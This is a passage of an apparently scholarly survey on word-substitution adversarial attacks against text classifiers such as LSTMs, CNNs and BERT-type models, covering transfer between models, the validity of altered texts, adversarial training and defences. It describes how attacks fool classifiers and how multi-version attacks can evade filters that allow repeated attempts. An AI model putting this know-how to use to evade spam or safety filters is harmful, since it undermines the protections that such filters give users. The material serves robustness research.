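If two models share a weakness, a text altered to fool one should often fool the other. Yuan and colleagues used this idea to compare 63 classifiers on MR and AG News. Sixty were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs or CNNs, which varied in their number of layers and took whole words, characters or both as input. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

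They attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset and took 500 altered texts that had fooled a source model *s*. The transfer rate r(s → t) is the share of these that also fooled a target model *t*. Some targets are easy to fool with any altered text, so they trained each target twice from different random weights and tested texts built against one copy on the other. This gives a base rate b(t). The gap is then

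b(t) − r(s → t)

averaged over pairs of models that differ in one factor. If texts built against a model's copy fool it 60% of the time, and texts built against a model with different tokenization fool it 30% of the time, the gap is 0.30. A larger gap means that the factor does more to separate the models' weaknesses.

| Factor that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
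|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embedding type | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The order is the same in all four columns. Under PWWS on AG News, different tokenization lowers the transfer rate by 28.6 points and a different architecture by 19.7 points. But under the genetic attack, no factor lowers it by more than five points.

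The tokenization result is stronger evidence about words versus characters than about words versus subwords, because only the three BERT-type models use subwords and the study has no BERT with word-level tokenization. These gaps also measure how similar the models' weaknesses are, and a model can have unusual weaknesses without being robust.

The transfer rates between architectures on AG News under PWWS are more informative about BERT. Each figure is the percentage of altered texts that fooled the target, and "BERT" covers all three BERT-type models:

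| Texts built against | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Texts that had fooled BERT also fooled the LSTMs 35.7% of the time, almost twice the rate in the other direction. This may be because an attack usually has to change more words to fool BERT, and a heavily altered text is more likely to fool other models too.

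Yuan and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that pretraining protects against transferred texts even when only the word vectors are pretrained. Averaged over all sources, the transfer rate was 41.5% for models with random starting vectors, 41.3% with word2vec, 41.2% with fastText (another table of static vectors) and 38.4% with GloVe. For the BERT-type models it was 21.0%.

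The IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues altered with TextFooler transferred even less between models. BERT was still 87.9% accurate on the reviews that had fooled WordLSTM, and WordLSTM was 85.1% accurate on those that had fooled BERT, so most of the loss in accuracy was specific to the attacked model.

Other attacks and tasks give higher transfer rates. On SNLI's sentence pairs, Jin and colleagues found that models correctly labelled only 49.4% to 67.7% of the texts that had fooled another model. When Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on IMDB reviews altered by BERT-Attack, BERT-base correctly labelled 83% of the reviews that had fooled an LSTM, and the LSTM correctly labelled 78% of those that had fooled BERT-base.

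The search method also affects how well adversarial texts transfer between models. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) compares its own search with particle swarm search, using HowNet replacements on Zang and colleagues' three datasets. On every dataset, texts from the new search transferred better between BERT and a bidirectional LSTM in both directions. BERT correctly labelled 58.9% to 77.5% of the new search's texts that had fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly labelled 49.7% to 79.4% of those that had fooled BERT.

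### Weaknesses that many models share

PWWS and TextFooler stop as soon as the victim model's predicted label changes, so the resulting text is often only just past that model's decision boundary. An attacker who wants to fool many models can target weaknesses those models share.

Yuan and colleagues combined six models and measured how much each possible synonym swap changed their joint prediction, averaged over the training texts. From this they made a ranked list of replacement rules, such as "brilliant" to "brainy" in positive film reviews. They then applied the highest-ranked rules to new texts, changing up to 30% of the words without querying the victim model.

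Averaged over all 63 models, the rules succeeded on 69.0% of AG News texts. PWWS succeeded on 69.1%, with the same 30% limit and an average of 176 queries per text. Against BERT, the rules succeeded on 33.0% of AG News texts and PWWS on 33.2%, but on MR the rules succeeded on 58.3% and PWWS on 78.5%. The 63 models included the six used to find the rules, which may have raised the averages slightly. But a similar list for SNLI did about as well as TextFooler against three models that were not used to make it.

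The training data may explain why the same swaps fool so many models. In MR, "brilliant" appears mainly in positive reviews, whereas "brainy" is strongly associated with negative reviews and not at all with positive ones. A model of any architecture can learn this accidental pattern from the reviews. Attacks succeed less often against BERT, which suggests that pretraining on other text weakens such patterns without removing them.

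An attacker can also send several altered versions of a text. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that uses a group of substitute models to produce K versions and succeeds if any version fools the victim. If each version independently had a 19% chance of success, the LSTM-to-BERT rate above, at least one of five would succeed 65% of the time. Versions of the same text tend to fail together, so the real rate would be lower, but a low transfer rate per text still gives a filter limited protection if it allows repeated attempts.

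### Does BERT resist words that BERT proposes?

Garg and Ramakrishnan noticed that BAE was sometimes weaker than TextFooler against a BERT classifier. They suggest this is because the classifier and the masked language model that proposes BAE's replacement words had the same parameters before fine-tuning. Words to which the language model assigns a high probability in a sentence may then cause only small changes in the classifier's internal vectors.

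Their MR results fit this idea. Using BAE instead of TextFooler raised BERT's accuracy after the attack from 30.7% to 44.1%, but slightly lowered the LSTM's and the CNN's.

However, BAE could be a weaker attack than TextFooler on every model. The counter-fitted vectors in Garg and Ramakrishnan's LSTM and CNN may have hidden this by making those two models more resistant to TextFooler.

Alternatively, a classifier that uses context might resist BAE's words because they fit their context, even if it never shared parameters with the model that proposed them.

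The shared-parameter explanation predicts that BERT's lead over an LSTM should be larger when BERT proposes the replacement words. Results from other teams mostly count against this. In Singh and colleagues' 2026 results on MR, BERT led the LSTM by 11.5 points under BAE, which uses BERT to propose words, and by 21.2 points under A2T, which uses counter-fitted neighbours.

BERT-Attack provides another test. The table compares Li and colleagues' results with those of Jin and colleagues for TextFooler. Figures are accuracies after the attack, in per cent:

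| Dataset | Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-base | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Yelp | BERT-base | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Yelp | WordLSTM | 2.1 | 1.1 |

On IMDB, BERT's own suggestions did slightly more damage to BERT than TextFooler's words did, and clearly less damage to the LSTM. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. On Yelp, BERT's suggestions did slightly more damage to both models.

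Li and colleagues also attacked BERT-large, which has its own pretrained parameters. If sharing parameters with the attacking model protected a classifier, BERT-base should have been more robust than BERT-large. It was slightly less robust, with accuracy under attack of 11.4% on IMDB and 5.1% on Yelp, compared with 12.4% and 8.2% for BERT-large. The two models also differ in size, and BERT-Attack differs from TextFooler in more than its source of words, so neither comparison rules out a small protective effect.

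### Arabic classifiers

Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, report that BERT is more susceptible than WordCNN and WordLSTM to words proposed by a BERT model. Their two datasets are hotel reviews with four labels, mostly in standard Arabic, and social media posts with three labels, mostly in dialect. The BERT victim was a fine-tuned version of AraBERT, a BERT pretrained on Arabic text. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The figures below are percentages, in the order WordCNN / WordLSTM / BERT:

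| Measure | Hotel reviews | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on the test set | 75 / 80 / 83 | 77 / 83 / 86 |
| Texts whose label changed | 50 / 51 / 51 | 30 / 25 / 26 |
| "Accuracy" before the attack | 32.09 / 34.82 / 88.59 | 45.15 / 47.48 / 90.55 |
| "Accuracy" after the attack | 32.05 / 33.90 / 73.90 | 39.31 / 41.73 / 63.62 |

The attack changed about the same share of labels for all three models, but it reduced BERT's confidence more. BERT's average prediction scores fell by 14.7 and 26.9 points, while those of the older models fell by less than six. The conclusion that BERT is more susceptible rests on these averages, which are reported as "accuracy" but don't measure the share of correct labels. WordCNN's average for hotel reviews fell by only 0.04 points, even though the attack changed half of its labels. Its scores were already low, so they had little room to fall.

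This is also a poor test of the shared-parameter explanation. Alshahrani and colleagues used one pretrained version of AraBERT to propose words and a different one as the victim, so the two did not start from the same parameters. Some of BERT's label changes may also have been reasonable. In one of their examples, the attack replaced "good" with "excellent" at the start of a hotel review, and BERT changed the label from Good to Excellent.

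They also conclude that BERT is the most vulnerable to transferred texts and say that Jin and colleagues found something similar, but Jin and colleagues' IMDB results show the opposite, with BERT losing the least accuracy. The Arabic transfer figures are also hard to interpret because, for every pair of models, the victim's accuracy on the original texts and its accuracy on the altered ones add up to almost exactly 100%. Two separate measurements of accuracy would not normally do this.

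Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, compared five transformers on positive and negative tweets. AraBERT, MARBERT and CaMeLBERT were pretrained on Arabic, while mBERT and XLM-T are multilingual. One attack replaced the most influential words with AraBERT's suggestions. Another replaced conjunctions with similar ones, without using a language model to propose them. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

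| Victim | Clean | AraBERT's words | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 81 | 36 |
| CaMeLBERT | 95 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 60 | 97.5 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 50 | 55 |
| mBERT | 87 | 47.8 | 83 |

AraBERT lost only 13 points to its own suggestions, while the other models lost between 24 and 44. But it lost 58 points to the changed conjunctions, more than any other model, so it was not generally robust. This fits the shared-parameter explanation better than the 2024 results do. However, the attack altered AraBERT's texts less than those of the other four models, which could also explain its smaller loss. Alajmi and colleagues didn't test an LSTM or a CNN, so their results can't show whether BERT-type models are more susceptible than the older ones.

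Alajmi and colleagues' character-level attacks also affected two subword models very differently. Adding Arabic vowel marks, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2% but MARBERT's only from 99% to 94%. The marks may break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. They suggest that MARBERT did better against a similar attack, which swapped letters for lookalikes, because its pretraining text included varied dialects and noisy tweets.

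Repeating the word-replacement attack with MARBERT's suggestions would help separate these effects. If shared parameters protect a classifier, MARBERT and AraBERT should each lose less accuracy to their own replacement words than to the other model's.

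## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

After-attack accuracy counts every changed prediction as an error, which is correct only if the original label still applies. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a doubtful example from TextFooler's attack on BERT, using film reviews from MR. The attack changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also label the altered text negative. If such texts are common, classifiers are more robust than their after-attack accuracies suggest. The ranking of architectures could also be wrong if the texts that fool one model lose their original meaning more often than those that fool another.

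### Rating one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) that nearly all successful attacks are invalid. They ran four attacks against BERT-base on AG News and Yelp, then paid crowd workers to judge individual word replacements. For each attack, the workers saw 100 pairs of words on their own and another 100 inside a short fragment of the text. They rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a seven-point scale where 5 meant "somewhat agree". In a trial run, many workers accepted the pair "good" and "bad", so the researchers added a note explaining that two words can fit the same context and still differ in meaning.

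| Attack | Average score, words alone | Average score, in context | Scored above 5 in context | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly fewer |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation, since nobody rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

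Σ_i p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replaced i words and q is the share of replacements with an average score of at least 5. With TextFooler's q of about 0.24, a text with one replaced word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two replaced words the chance is 6%, and with three it is just over 1%. The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning therefore depends heavily on how many words each attack changes.

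The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each change is acceptable alone. But the estimate could also be too low if good replacements cluster in certain texts, such as those whose key words have many close synonyms. Most of the attacks fail this standard with or without clustering. Even with perfect clustering, only about a quarter of TextFooler's texts would pass, assuming that each had a similar number of replacements.

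### Few replacements are true synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of changes in meaning by checking the replacement words against WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" matches the intended sense of "recommend", while "urge" is a synonym of another sense. The PWWS attack does not distinguish between senses. In one news item, it replaced "blood" with "lineage", so the altered text described a scientist who "analyzed his lineage" for poison.

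The attacked texts came from a public collection that accompanies *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022). In the 4,140 AG News items with which PWWS fooled BERT, 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms that matched the original word's sense in the text, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. A second count in the same paper gives 16% and 73%. Of TextFooler's replacements, 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense, 3% were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 5% were other forms of the same word. WordNet listed none of these relations for the remaining 91%.

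For PWWS, the WordNet test agrees well with the crowd workers, who accepted 13% of the replacements in context. For TextFooler, the workers accepted 24%, so the test looks too strict. It can reject reasonable substitutes because WordNet doesn't list them as synonyms.

Chiang and Lee also found that the usual filters miss many bad replacements:

- **Word similarity.** Cosine similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but is only slightly better than chance at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. Other forms of the same word, such as "voted" for "vote", tend to score higher than true synonyms.
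- **Sentence similarity.** The Universal Sentence Encoder gave texts with antonyms about the same scores as texts with synonyms. Even after up to ten words had given way to random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, close to the thresholds that many attacks use.

Jin and colleagues' own results also suggest that TextFooler's sentence filter has little effect. When they removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell only from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB.

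### Stricter constraints and BERT's accuracy

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved a text's meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". They then used further ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which had found new errors in half of TextFooler's texts. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search method as TextFooler. The table shows the percentage success rates against BERT for TFAdjusted and for versions that leave out one of the three constraints.

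| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All three tightened | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Without sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

With all three constraints, the average meaning score rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. People also found it harder to tell altered MR sentences from real ones. They were right 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Most of the constraints' effect comes from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the attack succeeds on more than half of the texts in every dataset.

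Yoo, Jang and colleagues ran both attacks on ready-made BERT models from the TextAttack toolkit and found an equally large difference. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.6% on IMDB, 18% on AG News and 4% on SST-2, while TFAdjusted left it at 84%, 91% and 89%.

Hauser and colleagues tightened the thresholds in steps. They also closed the loophole that lets TextFooler's texts drift, by comparing each new version with the original instead of the previous version. Success rates against BERT are again in per cent:

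| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5 | 11.1 |

Closing the loophole without changing the thresholds accounts for most of the drop on AG News and about half on Yelp. Adding a minimum word similarity also makes attacks that lacked one less successful. When the researchers required a similarity of at least 0.5, success rates on AG News fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack, and from 14% to almost zero for BAE.

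These low success rates don't measure BERT's true robustness either, because a strict threshold also rejects good replacements that a real attacker could use. The crowd workers accepted some words with similarities well below 0.9. But some of the remaining successes involve bad grammar. On AG News, 43% of TFAdjusted's replacements against BERT were other forms of the same word, such as "marketed" for "market". LanguageTool often misses these mistakes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported fewer than one error per text. Still, "world oil marketed" doesn't change the topic of a news item, so a classifier that changes the item's label has made a real error.

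### Raters who read the whole text

Raters who judged whole texts were much more favourable to the attacks. Jin and colleagues gave two native English speakers 100 MR sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool WordLSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT, mixed with the originals. The raters gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also scored each altered text's similarity to its original as 1 (similar), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 0 (dissimilar), and the average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

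The raters in Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE paper judged TextFooler less favourably. On one dataset they labelled 95.7% of the original texts correctly, but only 79.1% of the texts that TextFooler had altered. So about one text in six no longer received its correct label after the attack, compared with at most one in twelve in Jin and colleagues' MR sample.

These results can be right even if 96% of attacks contain a replacement that changes the meaning, because a text's meaning can change without changing its label. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances". The phrases differ in meaning, but the review goes on to say that the characters are estranged from reality, so it is still clearly negative. The calculation by Hauser and colleagues would reject the whole text for one such replacement, while a rater who is asked for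 the sentiment can ignore it and rely on the other words.

The wording of the question matters too. On MR, Jin and colleagues asked whether two texts were similar and got 0.91 out of 1, while Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning and got 3.37 out of 5. Two texts that share most of their words look similar, and people may not check the few that differ. The raters also saw different texts. Jin and colleagues' attack changed about three words in an MR sentence. Hauser and colleagues used the toolkit's version of the attack, which allows less similar replacements, and many of their texts were longer and had more replaced words.

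After-attack accuracy is measured against the original label, so it should be corrected for texts whose true label changed. On MR, TextFooler cut WordLSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%. If 8% of the successful attacks really changed the label, the model was right to change its answer in those cases, and its corrected accuracy would be about 9%, which is still very low. The low meaning scores matter more for judging the threat. A spammer needs the altered message to make the same offer, so an attack that turns the offer into nonsense poses little threat to a spam filter.

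### Does the ranking survive?

If the same share of altered texts lost their label for every victim model, the correction would leave the ranking mostly as it is. TextFooler's replacements are of about the same kind for each victim. Chiang and Lee counted the replacements on AG News that were synonyms in the right sense:

| Attack | CNN | LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 16.3% |
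| TextFooler | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| TFAdjusted | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler had to replace more words to fool BERT than to fool the older LSTM and CNN models. If each replacement is equally likely to change a text's correct label, the label will have changed in more of the texts that fool BERT than in those that fool the older models. BERT's true lead in robustness would then be larger than the published results show.

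Hsieh and colleagues found the opposite with attacks that replace a single word. Their raters recovered the right label for 68.8% of the Yelp reviews that had fooled BERT, but for only 52.1% of those that had fooled the LSTM, which is hardly better than guessing between two classes. They also found the texts that had fooled BERT more readable.

However, the attack on BERT was stricter. Each attack looked for the replacement that least changed the attacked model's own vector for the sentence, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that distances between BERT's vectors reflect meaning better than distances between the LSTM's. This may not explain the whole difference, because raters still recovered the label for 64.6% of the texts that fooled BERT without any such constraint. No matching figure exists for the LSTM, so the constraint's effect on its texts is unknown.

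The constrained attack had fooled the LSTM on 78% of reviews and BERT on 50%. How much of this 28-point gap is real depends on what the wrong ratings mean:

- If every wrong rating means that the review's sentiment had changed, valid attacks succeeded on about 41% of reviews against the LSTM and 34% against BERT. The gap shrinks to about six points.
- If raters gave a wrong answer only when they couldn't tell and guessed, half of their guesses were right by luck. They then recognised the label in only 4% of the texts that fooled the LSTM and 38% of those that fooled BERT. Valid attacks would have succeeded on about 3% of reviews against the LSTM and 19% against BERT, which reverses the order.

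Both calculations are rough, because Hsieh and colleagues don't report how well the raters did on unaltered reviews, and some wrong answers may come from inattention. But the results show that a difference in text quality can be large enough to matter. On MR, BERT leads WordLSTM by 8.4 points after TextFooler. That lead would disappear if the share of altered texts with a changed label were about 11 points higher for WordLSTM than for BERT. The published ratings can't rule this out, because Jin and colleagues' raters judged only the MR texts altered to attack WordLSTM and the SNLI texts altered to attack BERT.

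Yoo and colleagues ran a more direct test by attacking both kinds of model under strict constraints, and BERT always beat the LSTM in these search experiments. They based their word-similarity threshold of 0.9 for counter-fitted neighbours on Morris and colleagues' ratings, so BERT's lead there holds for close synonyms that people tend to accept. However, they did not have people rate the altered texts, and their sentence filter was looser than TFAdjusted's.

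Altered sentence pairs from SNLI are less certain to keep their meaning, because a single poor replacement can easily change the correct label. Some LSTMs held up better than BERT on this dataset. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, the best searches fooled BERT on about 20% of SNLI pairs when replacements were close counter-fitted neighbours, and on 89% when they came from HowNet. They did not attack an LSTM on SNLI, so the effect of strict constraints on BERT's disadvantage is unknown.

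Yoo, Jang and colleagues ran TFAdjusted against a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, but their paper gives success rates only for BERT, and the other models' results are in the released data. Chiang and Lee counted the replaced words in that data. On AG News, the successful TFAdjusted attacks replaced 1,682 words for the CNN, 1,796 for the LSTM, 1,227 for BERT and 1,400 for RoBERTa. Under ordinary TextFooler, the total was higher for BERT than for the CNN or the LSTM. If fooling BERT still takes at least as many words per text, TFAdjusted fooled it on fewer news items than either older model. Counting the successful attacks in the released data would show whether it did. Neither that data nor Yoo and colleagues' search experiments include DeBERTa, so they don't show how strict constraints affect its rank.

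## How adversarial training changes the ranking

A defended model's accuracy is hard to interpret without the same model's accuracy before the defence. Under TextFooler attacks on AG News, adversarial training raised the accuracy of Chen and Ji's LSTM by 3.4 points, from 45.0% to 48.4%, and that of their BERT by 18.9 points, from 11.8% to 30.7%.

Chen and Ji trained a base model and attacked its training texts. They then trained it on the original and altered texts together, attacked the new version, and repeated the cycle three to five times. They attacked every training text in SST-2 and TREC, and a random 10,000 in IMDB and AG News.

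### From last place to first

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler before and after this training, in per cent:

| Dataset | LSTM | CNN | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.05 → 12.36 | 1.98 → 2.53 | 4.72 → 5.60 | 5.22 → 7.96 |
| IMDB | 0.16 → 29.18 | 3.72 → 16.04 | 3.84 → 23.28 | 2.82 → 8.38 |
| AG News | 45.00 → 48.39 | 8.74 → 15.84 | 11.84 → 30.67 | 12.12 → 25.70 |
| TREC | 44.40 → 51.20 | 45.20 → 52.60 | 37.60 → 40.00 | 39.00 → 42.80 |

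On IMDB, adversarial training moves the LSTM from the least robust of the four models to the most robust. TextFooler's success rate fell from 99.8% to 67% against the LSTM, but only from 97% to 91% against DeBERTa. The LSTM's clean accuracy rose by less than a point, which is too little to explain the change in ranking.

Adversarial training reverses the IMDB ranking under PWWS. Among the base models, BERT scored highest (7.1%), followed by DeBERTa (7.0%), CNN (4.4%) and LSTM (0.3%). After training on texts altered by PWWS, LSTM scored highest (23.7%), followed by CNN (20.6%), DeBERTa (18.7%) and BERT (18.3%). The two transformers were too close both times for their order to matter.

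Adversarial training does not always change the ranking. On TREC under TextFooler, all four models stay in the same order. On SST-2 the gains are small, at seven points for the LSTM and less than three for each of the others.

BERT and DeBERTa were almost level on AG News as base models. BERT led by five points after training against TextFooler, but DeBERTa led by about 20 points (53.0% to 33.4%) after training against PWWS. Chen and Ji trained each model only once, so chance could account for part of these gaps.

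### FLAT

Chen and Ji argue that adversarial training can teach a model the right label for the wrong reasons. It raised BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler by 19 points, but lowered the agreement between BERT's rankings of influential words before and after an attack from 0.39 to 0.25.

Their own method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), gives every word an importance score φ between 0 and 1, which is the same in every text. During training, the model keeps each word with probability φ and blanks it out otherwise, so it learns to rely on a few high-scoring words. The training loss also includes a penalty

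γ · Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|

summed over each replaced word w and its replacement w′, where γ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model scores "fantastic" highly but ignores "marvelous". An attack that swaps the two leaves it to guess from neutral words such as "movie". The penalty pulls the two scores together.

FLAT beats ordinary adversarial training in all 32 comparisons of model, dataset and attack, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The largest gain under TextFooler is on SST-2, where the CNN's accuracy rises from 1.98% to 37.07%. The LSTM reaches 17.76%, BERT 12.41%, and DeBERTa, the strongest base model, only 11.59%.

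The CNN's result calls for caution. When Chen and Ji used FLAT to train a CNN on texts altered by PWWS, it kept only 14.8% accuracy under PWWS. The CNN they trained on texts altered by TextFooler kept 42.6% under PWWS. Training against the attack used in the test should normally help more, so the second CNN may have come from an unusually good run.

The ablation of FLAT on the LSTM also suggests that results vary between runs. Without the penalty and a second term that makes the scores selective, nearly every word gets a score close to 1, so FLAT should amount to ordinary adversarial training. But it gave 8.4% accuracy on SST-2, while ordinary adversarial training gave 12.4%.

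The CNN's gain carries over to attacks not used in its training. Its accuracy rose under all six other attacks Chen and Ji tried, for example from 20.3% to 55.0% under the genetic attack and from 5.6% to 10.4% under the particle swarm attack. Ordinary adversarial training on TextFooler's texts left the CNN slightly less accurate than the base model under four of the six. BERT and DeBERTa improved under all six, but never by more than 3.4 points.

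### How much BERT can gain

The 2019 experiments that introduced TextFooler included an early test of adversarial training on BERT. The researchers attacked the training texts of MR and SNLI, added the altered texts that BERT misclassified to the training data, and retrained the model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to replace 21.0% of the words on MR, up from 16.7%.

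Generating enough altered texts for adversarial training is slow with an attack like TextFooler. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to be faster. It ranks all the words at once by how strongly the model's loss responds to small changes in each word's vector, instead of deleting words one by one. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller network. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa normally for one pass through the data, then for three more passes, each with a new set of altered texts a fifth the size of the training set.

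The table gives attack success rates before and after, in per cent, so lower is better:

| Model | Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| BERT | TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 34.3 → 12.4 | 18.6 → 12.1 | 19.9 → 7.6 | 48.4 → 8.3 |
| RoBERTa | TextFooler | 95.2 → 82.4 | 94.4 → 91.0 | 74.5 → 68.7 | 96.7 → 91.4 |

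The training made both models much harder to fool with A2T itself, which puts strict constraints on word replacements. Against TextFooler, which allows looser replacements, the training helped on IMDB but hardly at all on MR, and it made BERT slightly easier to fool on Yelp. Clean accuracy rose slightly in six of the eight cases and fell negligibly, if at all, in the other two.

A defended model looks far more robust when tested on adversarial texts made for the undefended model than when attacked directly. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had successfully altered to fool an ordinary BERT, and the adversarially trained BERT labelled 94% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked the adversarially trained model directly, it still succeeded 66% of the time.

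A different training procedure can help BERT much more. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* reports adversarial training in which a fast attack generates new altered texts for every batch. On AG News, this training cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 87.6% to 25.1%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy under attack from 11.7% to 70.7%. Chen and Ji's BERT rose only from 11.8% to 30.7%. The newer tests capped the number of replaced words, which may have helped the trained model more than the base model. Even so, the training procedure seems to matter at least as much here as the choice of architecture. The improvement was smaller on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate fell from 99.0% to 75.3%.

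### Giving synonyms the same code

The synonym encoding method of Wang and colleagues trains a classifier without attacked texts. Before training, it groups words whose counter-fitted vectors are close together and gives each group one code, usually its most common word. The classifier reads these codes instead of the words, so if "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the input.

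They compared this with adversarial training and with interval bounds, a method that the next part explains. The table gives accuracy under PWWS in per cent:

| Dataset | Defence | CNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | none | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 40.7 |
| | adversarial training | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| | synonym encoding | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 89.3 |
| | interval bounds | 72.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 | – |
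| AG News | none | 37.5 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 68.0 |
| | adversarial training | 52.0 | 56.0 | 53.5 | 78.0 |
| | synonym encoding | 80.5 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| | interval bounds | 86.0 | 79.5 | 75.5 | – |
| Yahoo! Answers | none | 10.3 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 34.3 |
| | adversarial training | 12.5 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| | synonym encoding | 52.6 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| | interval bounds | 61.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | – |

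With synonym encoding, BERT still ranks first but loses most of its lead. On AG News, its lead over the bidirectional LSTM shrinks from 39 points without a defence to one point with encoding. Both recurrent models also overtake the CNN on that dataset. Encoding lowers clean accuracy by at most about three points in these tests.

Synonym encoding succeeded partly because Wang and colleagues built the attacks' synonym lists from the same counter-fitted vectors as its codes, so many permitted swaps did not change the encoded input. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, where PWWS used WordNet, a bidirectional LSTM with synonym encoding kept 61.9% accuracy on IMDB instead of 76.1%.

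### Proving that no substitution works

A failed attack doesn't show that a text is safe, because a better search might succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no permitted substitution changes the label. There are usually far too many permitted versions of a text to test them all.

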